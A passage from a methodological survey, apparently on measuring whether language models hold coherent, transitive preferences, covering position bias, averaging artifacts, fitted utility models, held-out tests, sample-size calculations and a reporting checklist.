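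The violations also differed in severity within each block. Human raters had judged the physical-care violation worse than the loyalty violation in every block, so a model that ranks physical care first and loyalty last may be responding to severity rather than principle. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge this but say it doesn't affect the test of whether a ranking exists. However, the differences in severity make some comparisons easier, which helps the models pass.

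### How averaging hides cycles and creates them

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, as many studies do. Four of the five models now fit both a single order and a mixture of orders, and all four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini fit a mixture even though none of its 12 separate sets did. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any of their own sets. (The paper makes the same claim about GPT-5.2, but its detailed results list the averaged ranking for both orders of GPT-5.2's fourth block.)

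Two invented examples, the second from Wasson and colleagues, show how this can happen. In the first, a model's choices form a loop when the options are presented in one order and the opposite loop when they are presented in the other.

| Example | Data | P(A,B) | P(B,C) | P(A,C) | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging hides two loops | First order | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Loop |
| | Second order | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Opposite loop |
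| | Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Ranking A, B, C |
| Averaging creates a loop | First set | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Ranking A, B, C |
| | Second set | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | Ranking B, C, A |
| | Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | Loop |

Averaging sets biases the mixture test toward passing. If every set fits a mixture of rankings, their average does too, because a mixture of such mixtures is still a mixture of rankings. But the average can also pass when individual sets fail.

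If position always adds the same amount to the log-odds of the first option, averaging over both orders cancels the effect and shows which option the model prefers for its content. But the effect may depend on the options. For Qwen 3 8B, Buchanan and Foster estimated an average advantage for the first option on one set of portfolio pairs and a disadvantage on others drawn from the same grid. Averaging over blocks is harder to justify because it combines answers about different acts. Wasson and colleagues averaged over orders and blocks at the same time, so their result doesn't show which of the two made the models look transitive.

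Wording can also matter. When Buchanan and Foster replaced their usual sentences with a compact list of the same numbers, the share of scored triads that were circular rose from 0.6% to 10.7% for Ministral 3 8B, after averaging over both orders. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) also reports that measured values vary widely when researchers change prompts and answer formats without changing their meaning. Letting the model reason first doesn't reliably help. The estimated position effect grew in all four models that Buchanan and Foster asked to explain their reasoning before choosing.

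### Testing each prompt before pooling

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. Collect a full set of comparisons for each combination of wording and order. For each pair, decide at random which option comes first, then swap every pair to make the second order. With seven options, a model that always picks the first one shown will then produce a ranking in only 0.24% of random arrangements.
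2. Test each set separately for loops, allowing for noise if the answers are sampled.
3. Count how many pairs have a different winner in different sets. Checking only whether two rankings are identical treats one swapped pair the same as a complete reversal.
4. Pool one thing at a time, starting with the two orders, then the wordings, then any different items that stand for the same category. Repeat the test after each step.
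5. Report the separate and pooled results together, including the number of sets that passed.

Splitting the data turns twenty answers per pair into ten in each order, so each separate test has less power. If researchers run a significance test on 20 sets at the 5% level, they should expect about one false positive even from a coherent model. They can avoid both problems by using exact probabilities for models that provide them.

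| Separate sets | Winners across prompts | Pooled data | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | Mostly the same | Ranking | One ranking that holds across the tested prompts |
| Rankings | Often different | Ranking or loops | A ranking that depends on the prompt |
| Loops | Often different | Ranking | An average tendency, but no ranking behind the individual answers |
| Loops | Mostly the same | Loops | A stable intransitive pattern |

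The second block in Wasson and colleagues' study may contain an example of the last row. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each had exactly one circular triad in that block, and it involved the same three violations in both orders: interrupting a mayor's speech, telling a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former US general saying he would never buy an American product. Position bias alone can't easily explain a cycle that appears in both orders, so this triad is a good one to retest with new wordings.

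## Judging a utility function fitted to few comparisons

A utility function can predict a model's choices well even when the model's preferences are incoherent. The function gives each option a score and predicts choices from the scores. Researchers often summarize a model's choices this way and treat good predictions as evidence of coherent preferences. With few comparisons, some set of scores will fit almost any answers. Even with many comparisons, good average predictions can hide a lot of incoherence.

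### Turning win rates into scores

In the Bradley–Terry model, each option has one score s, and

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives it 88%.

Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstone model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Here the utility of each option varies from answer to answer along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the chooser picks whichever option is higher at that moment. If the two utilities vary independently, their difference also follows a bell curve, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B². Therefore

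P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, A wins 84% of the time.

Researchers usually fit both models by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed answers most probable. In the Bradley–Terry model, the best scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, which can hide a loop in the choices. Suppose a chooser picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 90% of the time. Every option wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same score and every fitted probability is 50%.

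### How many answers could contradict the scores

Suppose a model picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 30% and C over D 60%. We can set D's score to 0 and work backwards. A 60% win rate requires a lead of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so C gets 0.41. In the same way, B gets −0.44 and A gets 1.76. These scores reproduce all three rates exactly, and we could find scores that do the same for any other rates on these three pairs.

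A fourth comparison, between A and D, would test the scores, because they already predict that A will win 85% of the time. An observed rate of 20% would contradict them.

In general, if E compared pairs connect N options, N − 1 of the pairs go into setting the scores, and the number of independent checks is

E − (N − 1)

The number of checks on the fit equals the number of independent loops in the comparison graph. A tree has no loops, so a utility function can fit its comparisons perfectly whatever the answers. Repeating a question gives a more precise estimate of its choice rate but adds no checks. With N options, a Thurstone model with a separate variance for each option has up to N − 1 further free parameters, which leaves even fewer checks.

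Accuracy on the fitted pairs is weak evidence of coherent preferences. If a chooser flips a coin for each pair, the best-fitting ranking still matches 100% of the choices when the compared pairs form a tree (no loops). It matches an average of 92% when every pair among three options is compared, and 90% with four options. It predicts new coin flips correctly only half the time.

### Fitted choices are always transitive

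In both models, A beats B more than half the time exactly when A has the higher score or mean. The predicted majority choices therefore follow a ranking, so the number of cycles among them is always zero, even if the real answers contain many cycles.

Researchers can also calculate how often three independent answers drawn from the fitted probabilities would form a cycle. This rate is above zero, but it measures how decisive the fitted chooser is, not whether its preferences are transitive. If each option in a triad beats the next one down 75% of the time, 11% of draws form a cycle. Doubling all the scores leaves the ranking unchanged but raises that 75% to 90% and lowers the cycle rate to 2%.

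This measure also understates strong loops. For the chooser with the 90% loop, the fitted probabilities imply a cycle rate of 25%, the highest either model allows, but its actual answers form a cycle 73% of the time. A low cycle rate is evidence of transitivity only if researchers counted the cycles in the actual answers.

### What held-out comparisons add

Researchers can test a fitted utility function on held-out comparisons, which they leave out of the fitting. If the model chose by coin flip, the function would predict about 50% of these correctly however sparse the comparison graph, so a much higher accuracy rules out coin-flipping.

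Researchers should hold out whole pairs, including both orders and every wording. Otherwise, the data used for fitting includes answers to the same question they are trying to predict. They should also check that a chain of the remaining comparisons still links the two options, because their scores can't be meaningfully compared without one.

Even on well-chosen pairs, accuracy can be high when loops are common. For example, a chooser might sort 500 options into equal-sized classes from best to worst and always pick the option from the better class. Within a class, its preferences might be firm but form loops, with each option beating about half the others. Scores can predict its choices between classes perfectly but do no better than chance within one. The table assumes random held-out pairs. Decisiveness is the average distance of the fitted probabilities from 50%, on a scale from 0 for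 a coin flip to 100 for certainty.

| Number of classes | Held-out accuracy | Decisiveness | Circular triads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 83% | 67 | 2.8% |
| 6 | 92% | 83 | 0.7% |
| 12 | 96% | 92 | 0.2% |

With six classes, this chooser has no ranking among the 83 or so options in each class, yet it reaches 92% accuracy and fewer than 1% of its triads are circular. Repeating the questions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the chooser always gives the same answers. Researchers would have to look at triads within a class, where about a quarter are circular.

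Held-out accuracy also needs an upper benchmark, because a fitted utility function won't predict every answer even when the answers come from scores plus noise. Researchers can estimate this benchmark by simulating answers from the fitted scores, with the same pairs and repeats, then refitting the utility function to those answers and measuring its held-out accuracy. If accuracy on the real answers is well below the simulated figure, something other than the assumed noise is causing errors.

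### Letting earlier answers choose the next pair

With hundreds of options, researchers often choose pairs adaptively, by fitting scores to the first answers and then asking about options with similar scores. This refines a ranking efficiently, but it changes what accuracy and cycle rates mean.

Adaptively chosen pairs are harder than average, so accuracy on them will probably be lower than on random pairs. A random held-out set gives a fair estimate of accuracy for the whole list. But most random pairs are easy. In the six-class example, only one in six falls within a class.

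Like a sorting algorithm, adaptive selection can skip comparisons that might have completed a cycle. After A beats B and B beats C, the fitted scores put A and C far apart, so the algorithm is less likely to compare them. This can push a coin-flipper's cycle rate below 25%.

Adaptive selection compares options that are closer in utility, so noise is also more likely to cause cycles. The two effects oppose each other, so researchers have to simulate the whole procedure to interpret a given cycle rate.

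### 500 outcomes and 8,965 pairs

Mazeika and colleagues applied these methods to 23 models and 500 outcomes. Their procedure was:

1. Compare each outcome with two others chosen at random.
2. Fit a Thurstone model.
3. Among the pairs not yet compared, find those in the closest 10% by fitted mean and the 20% whose outcomes have appeared least often.
4. Ask about 500 of these pairs, relaxing the limits or adding random pairs if there are too few, and refit.
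5. Repeat until the total reaches 8,965 pairs.

The table compares this design with the two task-choice experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which models chose between questions to answer or between pieces of professional work.

| | Mazeika and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, questions | Wang and colleagues, work tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 500 | 200 | 180 |
| Pairs compared | 8,965 | 900 | 720 |
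| Answers per pair | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent checks, one score per option | 8,466 | 720 | 560 |
| Closed triads | About 7,700 if pairs were random | 2,400 | 1,680 |
| Cycles counted in | Unclear | Observed answers | Observed answers |
| Held-out comparisons | Random pairs | None reported | None reported |

The 500 variances in the Thurstone model reduce the first study's independent checks to about 7,970, which is still plenty. The study's fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's majority choices on held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated chooser that answered "A" or "B" at random. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that this clearly separates coherent value systems from noise. The result rules out random answering, but the looping chooser with six classes would also score 92%.

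The cycle rates are harder to interpret. The paper reports them as base-10 logarithms, −1.61 (2.5%) for GPT-4o and −0.484 (32.8%) for random answers. GPT-4o is therefore not among the models below 1%. The rate for random answers is higher than the 25% expected from coin flips and higher than any rate that fitted probabilities could give. This may be because the count includes triads where two comparisons form a chain and the third ends in a 10–10 tie, which would give about 32% with twenty coin flips per pair. The paper refers readers to Appendix C for the procedure, but in the conference version that appendix covers limitations.

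The paper's figures don't settle some objections from other researchers. Wang and colleagues point out that the paper relies on stated preferences and mostly on abstract or unrealistic outcomes, though they find the same trend toward coherence in more capable models. Ajayi and colleagues found many reversals on ladders built from the same list of outcomes. Chawla and colleagues' rejections of a single ranking are less relevant because they assumed equal noise on every option, which the Thurstone model here doesn't.

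Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities were an artifact of one prompt format. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages and across changes in syntax, wording and labels. This is good evidence that the models weren't choosing by a particular label, but they could still have been favoring longer descriptions, which usually stay long in translation. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This is a harder test than predicting choices on held-out pairs, because the model has to produce the option itself.

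The study shows that one utility scale predicts the larger models' averaged answers on random pairs far better than chance, but not that their choices among similar outcomes are transitive. The answers to the adaptively chosen pairs may be enough to check this, since those pairs concentrate on outcomes with similar utilities. Reporting how often the raw answers to those pairs form cycles, and how often simulated rivals' answers do, would be more informative than another accuracy figure for random pairs.

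### Position bias or indifference

Averaging over both orders of the options turns a habit of always picking "A" into a 50–50 preference. Mazeika and colleagues defend this by arguing that models use the habit to express indifference when they have to choose. In their example, GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. They also found that averaging clearly improved held-out accuracy.

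Both findings also fit a simpler explanation, that being listed first adds a fixed amount to an option's score. Position would then decide the choice only when the two options have similar scores, as they probably do at $3,000. Averaging over both orders would remove much of that bias and improve the predictions, whether or not the model was indifferent. A better test would be to offer "no preference" as a third answer and check whether the model chose it for the same pairs.

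By contrast, Wang and colleagues argue that, when counting cycles, intransitive choices are incoherent whether they come from position bias or inconsistent utilities. That is reasonable for claims about how a model will behave with prompts in one order, but researchers need to separate the two causes to determine whether the model ranks the options themselves.

### Twenty separate sets of ten questions

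In the question experiment by Wang and colleagues, 20 models each chose between questions from ten categories, such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgment. Each category had 20 numbered questions, and the researchers compared a question only with questions of the same number from other categories. The comparisons therefore form 20 unconnected sets of ten questions. Within each set, every question was compared with every other, which gives 45 pairs and 120 triads.

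This design has very high power against coin-flipping. A coin-flipper would average 600 circular triads out of 2,400, with a standard deviation of 21. The order of the two questions was random, so a model that always picked the first one would also have a cycle rate of about 25%.

A fairer baseline would include the models' preference for one category of question. The researchers designed this category, "leisure", to elicit the kind of text models produce when they can write whatever they like, and models almost always preferred these questions. Leisure questions appear in 30% of the triads. None of those triads can be circular if the model always picks leisure, so a model that did this and otherwise flipped coins would have a cycle rate of 17.5%.

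Because there are no comparisons between sets, the scores also wouldn't reflect it if one set contained much more attractive questions than another. Adding the same amount to all ten scores in a set changes none of the predictions. The Bradley–Terry fit includes a penalty on large scores, which makes each set average zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this penalty anchors scores across sets, and they measure coherence only within sets.

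More capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. The correlation was also negative for six other measures of capability. But some models had a strong position bias, which can cause cycles when the order of the questions in each pair is random. Llama 3.3 70B's estimated bias would lead it to choose the first of two equally attractive questions 94% of the time.

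| Models included | Number | Correlation (Pearson) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, all models | 20 | −0.67 | −0.65 |
| Questions, without strong position bias | 14 | −0.60 | −0.43 (p = 0.13) |
| Work tasks, without strong position bias | 13 | −0.25 (p = 0.42) | −0.22 (p = 0.48) |

The change from −0.67 to −0.60 is small, and with 14 models the 95% confidence interval around −0.60 runs from roughly −0.86 to −0.10. These figures don't settle whether position bias explains the trend. The evidence from work tasks is much weaker, and the researchers say weak models with a strong position bias may have inflated the trend there.

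Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that capable models have fewer cycles in their underlying preferences. Preference strength also increased with capability (correlation 0.51). A model with a firm ranking produces fewer cycles as it becomes more decisive, so both trends could have the same cause. With only one answer per pair, researchers can't distinguish a model that makes fewer random errors from one whose preferences contain fewer cycles. The data does support the claim that more capable models contradict themselves less often when choosing among ten questions of different kinds, but it can't show whether any model has a single ranking of all 200.

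A correlation between capability and coherence also doesn't show how coherent the most capable models are. Wang and colleagues cite a concurrent study, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang, Horvitz and Wilder, 2026), which they summarize as finding only moderate internal coherence. Both results could be right, since coherence can improve with capability and still be moderate in the most capable models.

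### A coherence score that measures decisiveness

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, use fitted utilities to measure damage from training. Researchers sometimes train a finished chatbot on invented documents to give it a particular belief or habit, which can make its other preferences less stable. The paper proposes an alternative called grafting, in which researchers train a version of the model from before it became a chatbot, then add the resulting change in weights to the finished one.

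To compare the methods, Nutter and colleagues elicited pairwise preferences over 500 items, fitted a Thurstone model and calculated what they call μ-decisiveness:

average of |2P(A over B) − 1| over pairs of items

where P is the fitted probability. The table shows the scores multiplied by 100. The trained Qwen and Llama scores are averages over four installed behaviors, while the DeepSeek scores come from one behavior and one training run.

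| Model | Before training | Trained directly | Grafted | Share of loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 | 35% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 | 61% |

A score of 65.3 means the favored item wins 83% of the time on average, and a score of 33.4 means 67%. Grafting produced sharper fitted preferences than direct training in all three models. The researchers used the same items and method throughout, so this is good evidence of how the two kinds of training compare.

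Nutter and colleagues describe the lower scores as a loss of preference coherence, but μ-decisiveness can't distinguish incoherence from indifference. The looping chooser with three classes scores 67. If it were indifferent within each class and flipped a coin to choose between options in the same class, it would also score about 67, although its preferences would be complete and transitive. A fall in the score after training could mean that the model has more loops, more ties, noisier answers or a stronger position bias.

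More comparisons wouldn't solve this, because the fitted utility model cannot represent a cycle. Researchers would need to count cycles in the raw answers before and after training, and repeat the questions to see how much of any change is noise. Held-out accuracy would also help if they compared it with the accuracy expected from each language model's own fitted scores. Accuracy would still match that expected value if the preferences had only become weaker, but would tend to fall below it if new cycles had appeared.

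## Calculating how many comparisons a claim needs

Seventy-five answers can be enough to show that a model isn't answering at random, but confirming one weak cycle among three options takes about 700. Researchers so need to decide exactly what they want to claim before choosing a sample size. For most designs, simulating the study before running it is the safest way to find that size.

### Simulating the study first

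1. State the claim, the rival behaviour and the smallest departure from coherence that matters. "The model is coherent" is too vague. "Fewer than 1% of triads from this list are circular" is specific enough to test.
2. Draw the comparison graph and check that it has enough closed loops.
3. Simulate coherent choosers and rival choosers answering the exact list of questions, and run the complete analysis on their answers. Give the coherent choosers a realistic error rate.
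4. Read off the false alarms (the share of coherent choosers who fail) and the power (the share of rival choosers who fail).
5. If either figure is unacceptable, change the options, the repeats or the pass rule, and simulate again.
6. Fix the analysis before collecting data, including the treatment of ties, refusals and invalid answers.

In pseudocode, steps 3 and 4 are:

```
design = list of calls (two options, their order, the wording)
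passes = the complete analysis, from raw answers to pass or fail

for kind in [coherent, rival]:
    count = 0
    repeat 2000 times:
        chooser = new random chooser of this kind
        answers = chooser's answer to every call in design
        if passes(answers): count = count + 1
    pass_rate[kind] = count / 2000

false_alarms   = 1 - pass_rate[coherent]
power          = 1 - pass_rate[rival]
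weight_of_pass = pass_rate[coherent] / pass_rate[rival]
```

With 2,000 simulation runs, an estimated power of 80% is accurate to about 2 percentage points. The simulation should include any model fitting, a step that Chawla and colleagues also tested on artificial data.

Step 6 matters because researchers who choose the analysis afterwards can pick one that the model passes. If five independent analyses each reject the rival 80% of the time, the rival passes at least one 67% of the time.

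### When repeats help more than new triads

Suppose the claim is that a model ranks the options and errs on 5% of its answers. Those errors would make 4.75% of its triads circular. The alternative is that the model follows, without error, the rule described earlier, which picks whichever option is better on two of three unrelated features. That rule makes 5.6% of triads circular, so the two explanations are very hard to tell apart with one answer per pair.

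Asking each pair three times and taking the majority answer cuts the coherent chooser's cycle rate to 0.7%, while the rival's is 5.6%. The table assumes that no two triads share an option.

| Triads | Answers per pair | Total answers | Circular triads needed to fail | False alarms | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,540 | 1 | About 13,600 | 240 | 5% | 80% |
| 49 | 3 | 441 | 2 | 4.9% | 76% |
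| 76 | 3 | 684 | 3 | 1.8% | 80% |

Repeating comparisons reduces the number needed by about 95% here. But the coherent chooser is only 4.9 times as likely as the rival to pass the last design, because the rival also passes a fifth of the time.

### Separating two cycle rates

If triads are independent, a standard approximation gives the number needed to tell a cycle rate of p₁ from a lower rate of p₀:

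triads = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The constants correspond to a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. In the earlier example, where both choosers were 60% reliable, the cycle rate was 24% for the chooser with a ranking and 28% for the chooser with a loop. Telling these rates apart takes about 730 triads, or 2,190 answers. The formula relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is poor when the expected number of cycles is small. For the example with three answers per pair, the formula gives 47 triads, but the exact calculation gives 76.

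Comparing two models takes more data, because both rates are uncertain. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports how often language models acting as judges violated transitivity. The rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Distinguishing the first two rates takes about 170 independent triads per model, and distinguishing the last two takes about 1,500. (The paper calls some triads untestable, such as those where one option wins the first two comparisons. If its rates leave these out, random choice would score above 25%.)

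### Confirming one particular cycle

To confirm that a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, researchers must show that it makes each of these choices more than 50% of the time. They can test each rate at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests, because the claim requires all three tests to succeed. For an 80% chance that all three succeed, each test needs a power of 92.8%, since 0.928³ ≈ 0.8.

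If each true rate is 60%, this takes about 237 independent answers per pair, or 711 in total. At 75%, it takes about 37 per pair, and at 90%, 13.

These numbers apply to a cycle that researchers named in advance. If they first noticed the cycle in the data, they need new answers from the model to confirm it.

### What zero cycles can rule out

If the true cycle rate is p, the probability of seeing no cycles in k independent triads is (1 − p)^k. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/k, so 3/k is the upper 95% limit on the rate. Zero cycles in 100 triads are compatible with a rate of up to 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 triads, or 897 comparisons.

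One cycle raises the limit to about 4.7/k, so researchers who want to allow for one need 473 triads to rule out a 1% rate. A model with a true rate of only 0.1% still has a 26% chance of producing at least one cycle in 299 triads and so failing a test that allows none.

### Why triads that share options count for less

Thirty options form 4,060 triads, but 3/4,060 would be a badly misleading limit because the triads are not independent. Each comparison belongs to 28 triads and each option to 406, so one unusual option can create many cycles at once. In the earlier example of a chooser who averages 800 circular triads, the standard deviation was 54, whereas it would be 25 if the triads were independent. The 4,060 triads therefore measure that chooser's cycle rate only as precisely as about 900 independent triads would.

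For claims about a broader range of options, researchers should resample options rather than triads:

1. Draw 30 options at random from the 30 tested, allowing repeats.
2. Weight each closed triad by the product of the number of times its three options appear in the draw. A triad with a missing option gets a weight of zero.
3. Divide the weight of the circular triads by the weight of all the closed triads.
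4. Repeat 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is an approximate confidence interval for the cycle rate.

This resampling method assumes that the tested options are a random sample of the options the claim covers. It also fails when the data contain no cycles, because every resample then gives a cycle rate of zero. In that case, a safe upper limit can be calculated using only triads that share no options. Thirty options contain ten such triads, so the exact 95% upper limit on the cycle rate is 26%.

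That limit is cautious, but a random sample of options can miss a kind that causes loops. If one option in ten were of that kind, a sample of ten would miss it 35% of the time, however often researchers repeated the questions.

### Confirming a single order

Most tests of weak stochastic transitivity take it as the null hypothesis. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead takes as the null that transitivity fails somewhere, so rejecting the null is positive evidence for a ranking.

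The test needs the same number of independent answers, n, for every pair. If one option wins a share x of them, the evidence that the true rate isn't 50% is

2n × (x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2(1 − x)))

Suppose the majority answers rank A above B and B above C. At the 5% level, the evidence for A over C must exceed 4.23, and so must the combined evidence for A over B and B over C. Every triad has to meet both conditions. With 20 answers per pair, a single pair needs at least 15 wins to exceed 4.23 by itself, since 15 wins give evidence of 5.2 and 14 give only 3.3.

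Extra options don't increase the largest possible false-alarm rate, because each one adds more conditions to meet. Toyoda proves that this maximum rate is the same for any number of options as for three. In simulations with 100 to 900 answers per pair, the rate stayed close to 5%. With only 20 answers, a direct calculation for the hardest case that Toyoda identifies gives 4.8%.

The difficulty is getting enough statistical power, which here means a high enough chance that a coherent chooser passes the test. The table shows roughly how many answers per pair raise that chance to at least 80%, if the chooser follows its ranking equally reliably on every pair.

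| Answers that follow the ranking | 10 options | Total answers | 30 options | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 990 | 29 | 12,615 |
| 75% | About 75 | About 3,400 | About 105 | About 46,000 |
| 60% | About 500 | About 23,000 | About 700 | About 300,000 |

Real models usually choose less reliably between close options than between distant ones. The test still works with one near-tie between neighbors in the ranking, but not with two in a row. It also can't confirm an ordering with a three-way tie. Researchers who can read a model's exact probabilities don't need the test.

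### Two ways to spend 8,700 calls

Suppose researchers can make 8,700 calls to a model. They could compare all 435 pairs of 30 options ten times in each order, or they could compare 8,700 different pairs from a list of 500 options once each.

| | 30 options | 500 options |
|---|---|---|
| Share of possible pairs compared | 100% | 7% |
| Answers per pair | 20, ten in each order | 1 |
| Closed triads | 4,060 | About 7,000 if pairs are random |
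| Independent loops | 406 | 8,201 |
| Triads that share no options | 10 | At most 166 |

Both designs can easily rule out coin-flipping. Beyond that, they support different claims.

With 30 options, researchers can measure how often the model changes its answer and how often swapping the order of two options changes the winner. They can also confirm a strong cycle. If they named three options in advance and the model followed a cycle among them on 90% of answers, they would confirm the cycle 97% of the time, but if it did so on 75% of answers, they would confirm it only 24% of the time. Toyoda's test would confirm a single ranking 87% of the time for a model that follows its ranking on 95% of answers, but only 1% of the time for one that follows it on 90%. These results would provide little evidence about options outside the 30.

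With 500 outcomes, researchers can estimate how often single answers contradict each other across a wide range and test how well fitted utilities predict held-out pairs. If they randomize the order within each pair, they can also measure the average position bias to within about one percentage point. But they can't tell whether a particular cycle reflects a cyclic preference or a random error, or whether swapping the order would have changed a particular winner. This design therefore supports a claim about average consistency, but not a claim that the model has a stable ranking of all 500 outcomes.

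A compromise is to draw 20 separate sets of 15 options, compare every pair within each set, and ask each question twice in each order. This takes 8,400 calls, covers 300 options and gives 9,100 closed triads. Researchers can resample whole sets to get confidence intervals. The design can't test whether the sets fit into one overall ranking, and four answers per pair are too few to confirm weak preferences.

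### How many budgets guarantee detection

Simulations give the power against the rivals that researchers thought to include. For budget tests, Gauthier and colleagues derive a guarantee that covers a whole class of incoherent choosers at once. They ask how many budgets, n(δ, ε), are enough to detect any chooser in the class who is more than ε away from coherent behavior, with probability at least 1 − δ. (Their introduction uses δ for the power itself, but in the theorems it is the chance of missing the departure.)

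Their setup treats a chooser as a function that turns prices and income into a bundle of goods. The distance between two choosers is the average distance between the bundles they would buy, over the budgets that researchers might draw. The key assumption is smoothness. If prices and income change by a small amount, the bundle changes by at most L times that amount, and researchers know L. The argument then has four steps:

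1. Researchers draw budgets at random and observe a choice from each.
2. With enough budgets, any smooth function that fits the observed choices is probably within ε of the true chooser on average, because it has little room to differ between them.
3. If the true chooser is more than ε from every coherent one, no smooth coherent chooser fits the data.
4. A test that rejects whenever no such chooser fits will therefore detect the departure with probability at least 1 − δ. It never rejects a coherent chooser.

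With K goods, a sufficient number of budgets is, up to an unspecified constant,

(1/ε²) × (ln²(1/ε) × (L/ε)^(K+1) + ln(1/δ))

The exponent is K + 1 because a budget consists of K prices and an income, and the sample has to cover all their combinations. Each added good multiplies the main term by L/ε. Leaving aside the logarithm, halving ε multiplies that term by 32 with two goods, 128 with four and 2,048 with eight. Raising the confidence level increases the required sample size much less, because δ appears only inside a logarithm.

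Gauthier and colleagues stress that these are mainly existence results rather than ready-made procedures, since L may be hard to determine. The assumption is also doubtful for language models. A model that favors round numbers might jump from a 75/25 split to an 80/20 split after a tiny price change, which would violate the assumption for any moderate value of L.

The guarantee may not carry over fully to the standard GARP test. GARP accepts some data that only a less smooth utility maximizer could have produced, so the argument seems to require a test that enforces the same smoothness limit. Gauthier and colleagues say their results hold under random measurement error, but the false-alarm rate for exact GARP can't stay at zero, because errors can make a coherent chooser's recorded purchases violate GARP.

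The formula gives a worst case, and simulations by Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the number of budgets needed typically grows much more slowly. They simulated choosers who spend a fixed share of income on each of four goods, added departures of different sizes, and found the smallest sample that gave at least 90% power for each size. Their fitted curve implies that halving the departure raises the number of budgets needed for the utility-maximization test by only 37%. But they drew prices from 0.01 to 10, a wider range than real data usually offers, and mainly studied one kind of departure.

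Assuming a specific form of utility, such as one that is linear in every good, greatly reduces the number of observations needed to estimate preferences. But it doesn't help test for coherence, because it already assumes that the chooser has a utility function.

A result by Chambers and colleagues for choices between two options also assumes that the chooser has a preference to recover. They show that researchers can recover the preference of a chooser who sometimes errs by finding the preference that contradicts the fewest answers. Under certain conditions, the number of answers needed grows no faster than ln(1/δ)/r², where r is the smallest drop in expected agreement with the answers when a clearly different preference replaces the true one. Halving r therefore quadruples this bound.

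### Designs for four kinds of claim

The designs below are original calculations, not published recommendations. They assume independent answers in random order unless stated otherwise. The fourth column is for a model that follows one ranking on 90% of its answers to every pair. The last column gives the chance of a pass when the claim is false. The false case is coin-flipping in the first row and the hardest borderline case in the other rows.

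| Claim | Minimum design and pass rule | Answers | Coherent model passes | Pass if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than random | 6 options, all 15 pairs, 5 answers each; no cycles among majority answers | 75 | 92% | 2% |
| No common cycles (below 1% of triads) | 299 separate triads of randomly sampled options, 9 answers per pair; no cycles among majority answers | 8,073 | 77% | 5% |
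| One stable order | 10 options, all 45 pairs, 22 answers each; Toyoda's test | 990 | 85% | About 5% |
| Same order across prompts | 10 options, all 45 pairs, 27 answers each in 4 prompts (2 wordings, 2 fixed orders); the winners form a ranking, and the same option wins at least 19 of 27 on every pair in every prompt | 4,860 | 85% | 3% |

The first, third and fourth designs support claims only about the options tested. The fourth also covers only the four prompts tested, and the number of queries grows quickly with more prompts. Chawla and colleagues' 1,225 pairs, four wordings and two orders make 9,800 different prompts before any repeats. None of the four designs can exclude the possibility that the model follows a rule that gives every option a fixed score, such as the length of its description. Excluding that takes several wordings of each option, as described earlier.

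### What a study should report

- The exact model version, the dates of the calls, the temperature, and whether reasoning was on.
- The full list of options, how the researchers chose them, and what wider set of options the claim covers.
- The number of pairs, closed triads and independent loops, and the number of answers per pair in each order and wording.
- The number of ties, refusals and invalid answers, and how the analysis treated them.
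- The pass rule, when the researchers fixed it, and any later changes.
- The number of circular triads in the observed answers and the number of triads that could have been circular, separately for each prompt and after pooling.
- How often the winner changed when the researchers repeated the question, swapped the order or changed the wording.
- The pass rates of simulated coherent choosers and of each rival, with the assumed error rates.
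- A confidence interval from resampled options, and the smallest departure that the design had an 80% chance of detecting.
- The raw answers and the code, so that others can test rivals that the researchers didn't consider.
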